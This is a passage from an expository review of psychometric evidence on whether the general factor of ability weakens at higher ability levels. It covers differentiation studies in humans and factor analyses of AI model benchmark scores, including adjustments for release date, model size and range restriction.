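In principle, the error variance, which includes differences due to narrow abilities, can help distinguish a flattened scale from real differentiation. A scale that is compressed at the top shrinks these differences along with differences due to g. If able people really are more specialized, the differences due to narrow abilities should stay the same or grow.

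Studies that check how error variance changes with g have often found results that fit poorly with Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Sorjonen and Melin describe a study of 588 young Spanish adults who took 14 Wechsler subtests. It found some signs that loadings fall as g rises, but the error variances tended to fall too. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* reports the same combination in four tests taken by about 11,000 military recruits. Those tests were rather easy, with only 15% of the questions solved by fewer than 40% of the recruits. Tucker-Drob's model keeps the error variance constant across levels of g, so it can't test whether that variance changes.

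Luck alone is enough to make scores near the ceiling correlate weakly with any other measure, because it accounts for more of their variance. The variance due to ability is proportional to the square of the slope, so it falls by a factor of about 28 between 50% and 95% correct, while the variance due to lucky and unlucky answers falls only by a factor of about 5. On a 40-question test, if ability has a standard deviation of one unit on the logistic scale, luck makes up about 9% of the variance in scores around the 50% mark and about 34% around the 95% mark.

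### What survives the objection

One reply to the concern about ceilings is to stop using raw totals. The Woodcock–Johnson scores come from a Rasch model, a version of the logistic model that estimates ability from the difficulty of the questions a person can answer. A one-point difference near the top of the scale therefore represents the same difference in ability as one in the middle. Tucker-Drob also looked for scores piled up at the ends of the scales and found none. The results were much the same when the analysis included only the middle 68% of people, for whom the tests have plenty of suitable questions, so a ceiling can't easily explain them.

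Rasch scaling assumes that easy and hard questions on a test measure the same thing, which nobody can fully check. If the easy questions on a mathematics test need only counting and the hard ones need algebra, the test's g loading may change along the scale because the skills being tested change.

Molenaar and colleagues modeled answers to individual questions instead of total scores in *Differentiation of cognitive abilities in the WAIS-IV at the item level* (2017). In their simulations, the method had a false-positive rate of 2–6% and a 70–81% chance of detecting a real effect. When they applied it to the Hungarian norm sample for the Wechsler adult test, 1,112 people aged 16 to 90, the estimated effect was negative on all 14 subtests with results and significant on 11. The spacing between scores can't explain this result. But the method can't distinguish a weakening of g from a weakening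 of the narrower ability behind a single subtest, and Molenaar notes that an uneven distribution of ability in the sample remains a problem.

Forcing the scores into a bell curve, as Arden and Plomin did before splitting their twins, is a riskier remedy. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* includes a simulation that starts from bell-curve data without differentiation, removes the cases with the highest general scores, and then reshapes the rest into a bell curve. Reshaping stretches the crowded top end, which exaggerates the differences between people there. In a moderated factor analysis of the reshaped data, loadings fell by .08 to .10 for each unit of ability and errors rose by about .10. These false effects were larger than the effects in simulated data with real differentiation, where the figures were about .05 and .07.

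Better scaling also doesn't remove the effects of illness and low motivation, which Sorjonen and Melin simulated. When these effects were negligible for most people but left a few scoring far below their ability, 81% of runs met all three modern criteria for differentiation: curved loadings, errors that grow with g, and a long lower tail in g. Without these effects, no run met all three.

The kindergarten data suggest that results can depend heavily on how hard a test is for the children taking it. The two positive bends that Bardach and colleagues found were both at the start of kindergarten, in reading and in repeating numbers backwards. A test that is too hard for many five-year-olds would produce such bends. The card-sorting task had some of the strongest negative bends. Its original version was so easy that the researchers running the survey replaced it from second grade on, but the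 bends stayed strong after the change.

The abilities that show differentiation also vary between test batteries. Knowledge has by far the steepest drop in g loading among Tucker-Drob's adults, but two of the three Hungarian subtests without a significant effect were Information and Similarities, which draw on knowledge and verbal reasoning. In the German meta-analysis, effects differed between families of tests but rarely between kinds of ability, the opposite of what one would expect if differentiation came purely from the mind.

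g probably weakens somewhat as ability rises across the ordinary range. Careful studies with properly scaled scores keep finding a small negative c, and ceiling effects can't explain all of these results. It is harder to say how much of the −.046 is real, because a minority of people having a bad day would also make the estimate more negative. The evidence that any particular ability becomes less related to g is much weaker than the evidence for the average.

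### Why abilities might come apart

Several mechanisms could produce a negative c, and they lead to different expectations about the very top of the range.

If Spearman's energy account is right, the slope should keep falling across the whole measurable range of ability, and g should make almost no difference among exceptional people.

Other psychologists have proposed a bottleneck. In Mike Anderson's theory, as Tucker-Drob summarizes it, people have independent algorithms for different kinds of problems, but one basic processing mechanism limits how complex each algorithm can be. Detterman and Daniel argued similarly that a deficit in a central process limits every other process. Suppose a person's score on each task is the lower of their general capacity and their specific skill at that task. Someone with specific skills of 5, 7 and 9 and a general capacity of 3 scores 3 on everything.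 With a capacity of 12, the same person scores 5, 7 and 9, and raising the capacity to 20 doesn't change the scores.

If that is right, correlations should fall as ability rises through the lower part of the range, then level off once the bottleneck no longer limits anyone. This would explain why studies that include people with very low IQs find such large effects. Tucker-Drob tested for more complicated curves by adding a cubed term, which could detect a levelling-off. Only 2 of the 21 cubed terms were significant, and the resulting curves looked the same as the parabolas. This is mild evidence against a bottleneck that stops mattering somewhere in the middle of the range.

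A third explanation is that able people invest their ability in different things. Deary and colleagues compared intelligence to money, which poor families all spend on food and housing but rich families can spend on almost anything. *Developmental Differentiation and Binding of Mental Processes with g through the Life-Span* applies the idea to learning, proposing that greater mental power allows more varied investment in particular domains. If so, the most able people should differ most in whatever they have chosen to study and much less on unfamiliar puzzles.

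Tucker-Drob cites a study by Park, Lubinski and Benbow that fits this. Among adolescents in the top 1%, being relatively better at mathematics or at verbal tests strongly predicted whether they went on to scientific and technical or to literary achievements over about 25 years. Specific strengths therefore matter among very able people, but because the sample was drawn only from the top 1%, we can't tell whether they matter more in this group than among everyone else.

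The results for American schoolchildren fit the investment explanation less well. Domain-specific factors did become more important with age, as investment would predict. In mathematics, the loading rose from about zero at the start of kindergarten to .41 in fourth grade. But it rose even higher, to .54, for repeating numbers backwards, which few children practice. And in reading and science, specific skill made less difference among children with high g. In second grade, an extra unit of specific reading skill added about .59 to the reading score of a child one standard deviation below average in g, but only .17 to that of a child one standard deviation above. If children with high g were the ones specializing, the effect should be larger for them. Bardach and colleagues interpret the pattern as children using domain knowledge to make up for lower general ability.

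Age is a problem for all three explanations. Children gain general ability as they grow, so their abilities should become less correlated, but in Tucker-Drob's sample some loadings on g rose through childhood. Tucker-Drob speculates that the demands on children rise along with their abilities, leaving them no surplus ability for specializing.

Process overlap theory attributes more of the change in g's strength to the tests. It is related to sampling theory but distinguishes general processes, such as keeping attention on a goal, from processes specific to each task. People with weak general processes fail many kinds of questions for the same reason, while people with strong ones fail mainly for task-specific reasons, at least on questions of ordinary difficulty. Harder questions would strain the general processes again, so g should strengthen again among the ablest people on a hard enough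 test. The Woodcock–Johnson can't settle this because it has the fewest questions at the extremes of its scales.

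## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. They build a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculate correlations, loadings and first-component shares using the same arithmetic that psychologists use for people.

Interpreting the results is harder. Psychologists usually test a sample from a known population, such as American schoolchildren, and use its correlations to estimate the population's. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) doubts that AI models form a population in this sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, the set of models changes much faster than any human population, and a few design choices, above all size, affect nearly every score.

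Models are also not independent of each other. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many entries on public leaderboards are variants of a few base models. These variants are made by training a base model a little further, merging it with another, or compressing it. Companies also copy each other's methods and sometimes "distil" a rival's model by training their own model on its outputs. And a leaderboard may list one commercial model several times, once for each setting of how long it reasons before answering.

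Near-duplicate models make results look more precise than they are. Suppose two benchmarks correlate .50 across 100 models. If the models are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .34 to .63. If the 100 entries are really ten models listed ten times each, it runs from −.19 to .86. Duplicates can also make the general factor look stronger or weaker than it is. Ten versions of a model that scores well on coding but poorly on knowledge will lower the correlation between the two, while ten versions of a model that scores poorly on everything will raise it.

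### The first studies

Ryan Burnell and colleagues published the first factor analysis of language models in 2023, covering 29 models and 27 tasks. The models ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. According to Kearns, the mean correlation between tasks was .56, and Burnell's team identified three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modeling, which is the prediction of text.

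A general factor could still account for part of all three factors, since comprehension correlated .51 with reasoning and .43 with language modeling. Comprehension also correlated .70 with the logarithm of model size. But 29 AI models were hardly enough to settle how many factors there were, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

In 2024, Ilić and Gignac published a much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 entries from a public leaderboard and tried to remove near-duplicates. A clustering algorithm removed about 1,200 entries. Later they dropped models that had the same number of parameters as another model and a similar name, which left 591. The results were much the same with 2,415, 1,599 or 591 models, so the exact pruning rule probably didn't matter much.

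All twelve tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of .73. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors based on human abilities, but that model had no sensible solution. A model with a general factor and one smaller factor, for reading and knowledge, fitted acceptably. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

This general factor is stronger than the one found in people. Ilić and Gignac put the typical correlation between human tests at .45 to .50, and they suggest that measurement error explains part of the difference. People get tired and distracted, and their tests are short, whereas a model can answer thousands of questions. But if human tests have a reliability of .88, as one test manual reports, removing the error would raise a correlation of .475 only to .54. If their reliability were .775, a more pessimistic figure, the correlation would rise to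 .61, still well below .73.

The choice of tests probably matters more. Nine of the twelve came from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated .98 or .99 with each other. Tests that overlap this much will produce a strong general factor in almost any group.

The models may also differ more in general ability than people do. A wider range of ability raises correlations, just as range restriction lowers them. If human tests correlate at .475, tripling the variance in general ability while leaving the test-specific variance unchanged would raise the correlation to .73. This requires a standard deviation in general ability about 1.7 times as large, which is plausible given that the models in the sample ranged from around 100 million parameters to more than 80 billion.

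### Newer models and harder benchmarks

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of .73 between pairs of benchmarks. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so unevenly spaced scores don't affect it. The median was .79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and .68 for benchmarks in different categories. The gap would be much wider if mathematics and coding were largely separate skills.

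Some of the correlations are unreliable, because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of these correlate at least .7 with any given ranking, so two unrelated benchmarks would reach .7 about 12% of the time. Small samples can also hide a relationship. Krakauer, who also accepted pairs with five models in common, reports a correlation of only .04 between a set of short programming tasks and a harder version of MMLU.

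Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used more complete data in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, with scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above .76 on it. They then gave ten models tests that neuropsychologists use with people. The combined score on these tests correlated .86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but scores on a picture version of Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, correlated only .09 with that average. Standard benchmarks may therefore miss an ability that matters for visual puzzles, although with only ten models the true correlation could easily be .6.

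*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed study of recent models. Its data come from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model itself in the same way. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each being one model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results use only those 96. The mean rank correlation between benchmarks was .79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

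| Study | Models | Tests | Mean correlation | First-component share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | .56 | 58% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | .73 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | .64 | 62% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | about .75 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | .79 | 79% |

The first two shares are calculated from the mean correlations with the formula used for Spearman's twelve tests. The share for Haznitrama and colleagues comes from a factor analysis, which tends to give a slightly lower figure, and their mean correlation is inferred from it. The table doesn't show that the general factor has become stronger since 2023, because the benchmarks and the kinds of models also changed.

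*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that the first component explains 95% of the variance, but this may not be evidence of a general factor. The audit used only ten models. Its table of scores has 23 rows and ten columns, and the analysis standardized the columns, so these appear to be the models rather than the tasks. If so, the 95% means that the same tasks tend to be hard for all the models. That could be true even if a model's skill at one task didn't predict its skill at another.

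### How release date and size inflate the factor

Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. METR's measurements of task length cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). In a set that includes both, scores on different tasks will be highly correlated even if models from the same year have quite different strengths.

Suppose release date accounts for half the variance in each of two benchmarks, and the benchmarks have nothing else in common. They will still correlate .50. More generally, if two benchmarks correlate r and date accounts for a share d of the variance in each, their correlation after removing the effect of date is

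(r − d) / (1 − d)

With r = .79 and d = .5, it falls to .58.

Zhu made this kind of date adjustment by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, subtracting the predicted scores, and repeating the factor analysis on what was left. Zhu used a three-factor model and measured the first factor's share of common variance, which excludes variance specific to single benchmarks. The share fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no change. Zhu had decided before the analysis that a drop had to be at least 15 points to support the hypothesis, and reported the test as failed.

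The share is unstable. Keeping one entry per base model left 89 models and raised the share to 90.2%, and adjusting for date then lowered it by 24.1 points. Using rank correlations raised the unadjusted share to 94.5%. The three factors overlap so much that small changes in method can move a lot of common variance from one to another. The first-component share of 79.4% doesn't depend on how that variance is divided among the factors. Neither does the result of the standard test for the number of factors, which kept only one both before and after the date adjustment.

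Release date accounts for about half the variance in models' scores on the first factor. Zhu also used three algorithms to sort 409 configurations into groups. The best solution from each had two groups, which differed in overall performance rather than in their pattern of strengths. In one of these solutions, the weaker group had a median release date of September 2025 and an average overall score of 13.7, compared with March 2026 and 37.1 for the stronger group.

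Kearns instead adjusted for model size, using 4,395 models that anyone can download and their scores on 19 groups of puzzles on topics such as logic, sarcasm and sports. Size accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variance in each group. Adjusting for it lowered the mean correlation from .64 to .48, and some correlations became slightly negative. The variance of the first component fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% of the total to 49%. The formula above gives the same fall in the mean correlation if size accounts for 31% of the variance in every group, which is near the middle of the observed range.

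Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor model, one factor had 72% of the common variance, while in a model that included size the largest factor had only 41%. But that model differed in another way as well, because Kearns had transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped relation between ability and accuracy. With the transformation and without size, the largest factor also had 41%. The transformation, not size, broke up the dominant factor. (Zhu took the 15-point threshold from an earlier misreading of these figures as the effect of adjusting for size, and says so.)

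Another of Kearns's results suggests that the puzzle scores share something besides size. Kearns held out one group of puzzles at a time and predicted the top fifth of scores on it. Predictions from the other puzzles beat predictions from size alone in all 19 cases. If the scores shared only size, size alone should have predicted them at least as well.

Hardy and colleagues reached a more moderate conclusion from more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. They preferred a statistical model with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Scores on the general factor rose reliably with model size. Scores on most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly rose, with the main exception of the factor for MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU. Training choices could also raise some specific skills while lowering others. Models set up to follow instructions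 in a chat format scored much higher on the factor for an instruction-following benchmark, but lower on the factor for a benchmark of reasoning about stories.

Hardy and colleagues' results also suggest that a ranking is least trustworthy at the top. When they ranked models by the general factor, adjusting for who had submitted each model and how it was trained, only one model from the top 1% of the original leaderboard stayed in the top 1%. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. The adjustment may also have removed some real differences between models, since some contributors presumably train better models than others. Who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than its architecture did.

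Adjusting for size works for downloadable models, whose developers publish parameter counts. Most leading companies keep theirs secret, so a study of frontier models has to adjust for something else, such as release date, which stands in for size, data, algorithms and training methods together. In the 58 configurations for which Zhu knew the amount of computation used in training, adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, and adjusting for both date and computation lowered it by 9.3. There was therefore no sign that computation explained any more of the factor than date already did. Kearns measured the drop in the mean correlation and Zhu measured the drop in the share of common variance, so comparing their results can't show which adjustment has the larger effect. Much of the positive manifold remains after either adjustment.

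The original correlations are still correct, since newer models are better at most things and larger ones usually are too. Both adjustments remove part of the spread in general ability, as testing children from a single school grade would. This range restriction lowers the correlations even if no model has become more specialized. The unadjusted figure is the right one for comparing a model from 2023 with a model from 2026. The adjusted figure is needed to choose between two models released in the same month, or to judge whether today's strongest models have different strengths. Zhu's adjusted figure is probably somewhat too high for that purpose, because progress doesn't follow a straight line and part of the time trend will remain in the scores.

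### When one factor is not enough to predict scores

The number of factors a study reports depends a lot on the rule for counting them. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found a small number of skill-like factors in 60 models' scores on 44 benchmarks. Zhu puts the number at eight and attributes it partly to Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with more variance than a single benchmark. When there are few models, components can easily pass this rule by chance. If 60 models had random scores on 44 benchmarks, the largest component would have the variance of about three benchmarks, and more than a dozen components would pass.

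Parallel analysis is stricter. It keeps a component only if its variance exceeds what random data of the same size would usually produce. Haznitrama and colleagues used it to identify their single factor, and Zhu used it on data from 96 models. Zhu's first component had a variance of 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79, but the second had a variance of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept only one factor.

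Zhu examined whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure something that academic benchmarks miss. Four of the twelve benchmarks were of this kind. One has judges compare models' work on professional tasks, another tests work in a computer terminal, and two test whether a model can use tools to deal with a simulated customer. These four did not form a separate factor under parallel analysis. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four had their highest loadings on the same one. But a harder terminal benchmark and a test of broad knowledge that penalizes made-up answers did too, so the factor isn't clearly about economic work.

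This test is structural because it concerns how the correlations are organized. Zhu also ran a predictive test, hiding each economic benchmark in turn and using a statistical method to predict the models' scores on it from the other eleven. One version used only a model's average on the eleven, and another used the model's scores on three factors. Zhu re-estimated the factors for each round so that the models being predicted had no influence on them.

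The average alone predicted 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors predicted 81%. The mean squared error fell by .037 (95% interval .019 to .055), so the typical error fell from .47 to .43 standard deviations. Predictions improved by more than chance would explain for three of the four economic benchmarks. They improved slightly more, on average, for the eight other benchmarks, so what the single average misses isn't specific to economic work.

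The two tests can both be right, even though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose there are two distinct kinds of benchmark, eight academic and four work. Benchmarks of the same kind correlate .83 with each other, and any academic benchmark correlates .77 with any work benchmark. Predicting a hidden work benchmark from a separate average for each kind, instead of one overall average, lowers the squared error by .038, almost exactly the improvement Zhu found. Yet the second component has a variance of only .49, so parallel analysis would reject it. Adding more models wouldn't help, because the threshold never drops below 1.

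A component must explain a lot of variance to pass parallel analysis, but a small one can still improve predictions if it is consistent. AI benchmarks can therefore show "one factor" under this test even when models really differ across domains, as long as those differences are small compared with the differences in overall capability.

The predictive result also depends on the method used. It holds for two linear methods, which add up the factor scores with fixed weights. With two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups at cut-off points, using three factors raised the squared error by .23 and .18. Tree methods need more data to approximate a straight line, and they predicted worse than the linear methods even from the single average, so 96 models may have been too few for them. But the analysis plan hadn't specified a method, and Zhu chose a linear one for the main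 result because it had the lowest error.

Some of the gain may also come from benchmarks that are very similar to each other. When Zhu hid one terminal benchmark, the harder terminal benchmark was still among the other eleven, and a prediction from three factors can give it more weight than a plain average does. Zhu didn't run the tougher test of hiding all the economic benchmarks at once.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), which covers far more benchmarks, also favors more than one factor. It collects 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers hid some of the scores and tried to recover them, keeping only one setting per model so that a method could not copy a hidden score from a near-duplicate. Two factors worked best, because one missed useful information and a third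 added more noise than signal.

With two factors, half of the predictions came within 4.6 points of the true score. Scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted the rest of a model's published scores with a median error of 3.9 points. Such predictions are good enough to decide whether a benchmark is worth running, but they are likely to miss the score of a model that is unusually strong in one area.

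## Whether the general factor weakens among the strongest models

A set of models can have a strong general factor overall but a weak one among the best models. Checking for this requires comparing models of different strength, which few researchers have tried. Krakauer comes closest, by comparing models released in different periods. Newer models are usually stronger, so if the general factor weakens as models get stronger, it should also weaken over time.

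The data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. Early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks, and companies stopped reporting results on many of the older ones. Krakauer therefore compares the periods using 22 models that all have scores on the same four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

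| Period | Main development | Models | Mean correlation | First-component share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 – February 2023 | Early scaling | 3 | .72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | Very large models built in similar ways | 8 | .90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | More competitors, more varied designs | 7 | .73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | Models that reason at length before answering | 4 | .43 | 64% |

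Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. All abilities improved together while every company was training ever larger models in much the same way, but they started to become less correlated once companies began to specialize.

### How little four models can show

The most dramatic number in the table, 64%, comes from four models. For a single pair of benchmarks, a correlation of .43 across four models has a 95% confidence interval from about −.91 to .98. The .43 here is an average of six pairs, so it is somewhat steadier. But all six pairs come from the same four models, so one unusual model can shift them all.

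Random scores would give nearly the same share. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average, because so few points always line up to some extent. With three models the average would be about 72%, not far below the 79% in the first row. Even with seven models, Krakauer's own check with shuffled scores found that one shuffled table in twenty gives a share above 64%. The results for the last period are therefore compatible both with no general factor and with one as strong as before.

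Krakauer also sees a hint of a second factor in the last period, because the second component's reported variance of 1.88 is above the usual cut-off of 1 (Kaiser's rule). But 1.88 is impossible, because the variances of the components of four standardized benchmarks add up to 4. The first component accounts for 64% of that, or 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for the other three combined.

The likely cause is that the software divides by n when it standardizes the scores but by n − 1 when it calculates the variances, which multiplies every variance by n/(n − 1). Krakauer's appendix supports this explanation, since it gives .24 and .42 for the second components of the two middle periods, where the main table has .28 and .49. Correcting the error reduces 1.88 to 1.41 and the first period's 1.24 to .83, which is below the cut-off. The 1.41 still passes, but four models produce at most three components,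 whose variances must average 1.33, so it is only slightly above average. Krakauer acknowledges that the two-factor result is only descriptive and that four models can't confirm it.

### The fall from 92% to 77%

The drop between the second and third periods is better supported. When Krakauer adds GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the share falls from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that this fall must be real, because models released within a few months of each other hardly differ by date.

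Seven models per period are still very few. The two shares correspond to mean correlations of about .89 and .72, and for a single pair of benchmarks, a difference of that size is smaller than its standard error. The earlier period also lasted 13 months, while the later one lasted six. Krakauer estimates that scores were rising by 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH, so the earlier period contains more of the time trend that makes benchmarks correlate.

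Range restriction could account for the rest. Krakauer scales the first component so that the weakest of 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, scores 0 and the strongest scores 100. The second period includes both Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4, which scores 58. In the last period, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 both score 100. If only the spread of general ability changed, reducing its standard deviation by 45% would lower the mean correlation on the four benchmarks from .90 to .73, and reducing it by 71% would lower the correlation to .43.

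Some of the benchmarks were also getting too easy, which lowers correlations. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third. Krakauer treats scores above 90% as too high to tell models apart, and estimates that MMLU scores level off at about 94%.

When Krakauer adds the models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share on the four benchmarks stays above 90% throughout, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. This is poor evidence that the general factor is still strong among the newest models, because the old, weak models remain in the calculation and keep the range of scores wide.

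The other result is more informative. When Krakauer subtracted the linear time trend from scores on each of the five benchmarks, the first component's share across 19 models fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive, with a mean of .71, and the comparison with shuffled scores still supported exactly one factor. Krakauer notes that the share within the third period was also 77%, and takes this as a sign that AI as a whole has already moved to a weaker general factor. But the 19 models include the seven from the second period, whose share was 92%, so the match may well be a coincidence. Subtracting the trend is also a form of range restriction.

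### Trade-offs that arithmetic creates

Krakauer finds stronger signs of specialization underneath the general factor. With the first component removed, seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks are negative, and their mean is −.24. Krakauer concludes that knowledge trades off against programming, and school arithmetic against competition mathematics.

Most of this result follows from the method. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores then sum to about zero, which forces the mean correlation between benchmarks to be about −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of benchmarks. For five benchmarks that is −.25, and Krakauer found −.24.

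We could learn about the models only from the pattern of these leftover correlations. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at .59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at .53, so there may be one group of benchmarks for hard reasoning and another for routine procedures. But the grouping isn't stable. The leftover correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from .92 in the second period to .13 in the third, again with seven models in each.

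Krakauer's "Great Rotation" is a small change in the general factor, despite its name. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the set of models changes the weights of the five benchmarks, which turns the first component by 6.4 degrees. The old and new components have a cosine of .994, so they would rank models almost identically.

### Sorting models by strength instead of date

Other researchers have compared strong and weak models directly, using the effective number of dimensions. This is the square of the sum of the component variances, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when all benchmarks rank models identically and K when K benchmarks are unrelated. If every pair of benchmarks correlates r, it is

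effective dimensions = K / (1 + (K − 1)r²)

Six benchmarks that all correlate .69 have about 1.8 effective dimensions. (Krakauer uses the measure too, and reports that it rose to 1.9 on the five benchmarks as reasoning models arrived. But the component variances for all 19 models give 1.23, which is also the figure in Krakauer's own discussion section. One of the main signs of a new dimension therefore looks like an error.)

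*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) calculated the effective dimensions for all the models on a leaderboard and then for only the strongest. The largest set has 4,576 downloadable models scored on six benchmarks. A second set has 295 models scored on twelve benchmarks, and a third has 37 models scored on the seven tasks of the LiveBench leaderboard.

The last column of the table shows what range restriction alone would produce. The calculation assumes a single general factor that is equally strong at every level, equal correlations between benchmarks, and scores that follow a bell curve. It selects the strongest models by their average score.

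| Models | Strongest group | Dimensions, all models | Dimensions, strongest group | Expected from range restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,576 | Top 50% | 1.78 | 2.45 | 3.3 |
| 4,576 | Top 20% | 1.78 | 3.17 | 4.5 |
| 4,576 | Top 10% | 1.78 | 3.94 | 5.1 |
| 295 | Top 50% | 2.11 | 4.80 | 4.5 |
| 37 | Top 50% | 2.63 | 4.74 | 5.2 |

The number of dimensions more than doubles from all 4,576 models to the top tenth, but range restriction alone would have nearly tripled it, so the increase is not clear evidence of differentiation. Only the group with twelve benchmarks exceeds its expected value, and Wang found that keeping one model per family lowered that group's figure from 4.80 to 4.33.

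This doesn't show that the general factor gets stronger among good models. If the leaderboard has a long upper tail, the top models differ more than a bell curve implies, and the expected values in the table are too high. Still, the rise in dimensions gives no reason to think the factor weakens.

Wang's analysis of Epoch AI's data instead suggests that capabilities differentiate less among the strongest models, with 7.12 dimensions for 49 models on 31 benchmarks and 5.71 for the strongest 25. This result deserves little weight because many scores were missing and Wang replaced them with each benchmark's average. The largest subset with no missing scores had only 32 models and four benchmarks.

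Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, sorted the same 4,576 models by average score and calculated the number of effective dimensions within a sliding window of 500 models. The number fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. In repeated samples of 300 models from each of the last two groups, the strongest group always had more effective dimensions, by about 1.1. They suggest that top developers train their models in more varied ways, with some focusing on reasoning, some on following instructions and some on knowledge.

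That may be right, but the measure squares each correlation, so negative correlations lower the number of dimensions just as positive ones do. Sorting by average score creates negative correlations within each window, so the low point could come from a strong general factor or from the sorting. When Sha and Zhao repeated the analysis after giving each benchmark equal variance within each window, the overall downward trend became stronger, which suggests that the recovery at the top was weaker or shorter in that version.

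The choice of models can even reverse a correlation. Across the whole leaderboard, MATH correlated about .5 with MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, but Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −.64 in a subset of 188 mostly well-known models. Within that subset, the negative correlation was weaker among models with more than 35 billion parameters (−.30) than among those with 14 to 35 billion (−.68). Someone who saw only the subset might conclude that AI models have no general factor.

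### Frontier models of similar age

Nearly all the models on these leaderboards are well behind the frontier. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares scores on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, which has models fix real bugs in software projects. It covers 34 leading models from ten companies, released between June 2024 and March 2026. Scores on the two benchmarks correlated at .72 (95% interval about .51 to .85). Keeping only one model per release left 23 models and a correlation of .65. Dropping the models that solved fewer than 40% of the bugs removed just two, and the correlation hardly changed, at .69.

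Nine of the models also had scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The three correlations were .65, .65 and .89, and the first component accounted for 82% of the variance. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .65 runs from about −.02 to .92.

These figures make a collapse of the general factor unlikely, at least for the skills that the three benchmarks cover. Zhu's figures do too, since the first component explained 79% of the variance among models released through July 2026. But Amin's models span almost two years, so part of the correlation reflects release date, and neither researcher compared the factor in stronger and weaker models.

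The very top of Amin's list can't show whether the general factor weakens among the strongest models. The five best coding models are within 1.3 percentage points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, while their GPQA Diamond scores span 9.1 points. The coding scores are so close that small differences in how each company ran the benchmark could decide the coding ranking.

### Two studies of model size and breadth

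Two papers from 2025 do not test for differentiation, though they may seem to show that abilities become separate in AI models. In *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gathered results for more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks that ranked models in a similar order. Among 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, most reading benchmarks formed one group and the school and university exams another, while three summarization benchmarks fell into three different groups. The groups differed for models with 10 to 20 billion parameters, and Zan and colleagues conclude that abilities appear and disappear as models grow.

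Benchmarks can move between groups while the average correlation stays the same, so a change in grouping doesn't mean that the general factor has weakened. Sampling error would also move some benchmarks, because there are only about 30 larger models. In a sample of that size, a true correlation of .5 can easily come out as .2 or .7. Models with 20 billion parameters are also small, so the results are weak evidence about the frontier.

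Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, gave six older models 1,000 questions from the American bar exam and 240 items from psychological tests of logic and probability. They found correlations between −.11 and .29 between law and reasoning scores, and concluded that narrow and broad abilities are disconnected in language models. But they calculated a separate correlation within each model, apparently from seven pairs of scores. A general factor would appear as a correlation across models, and across these six, the average law score and the average reasoning score correlate at .83. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the data don't show a disconnection.

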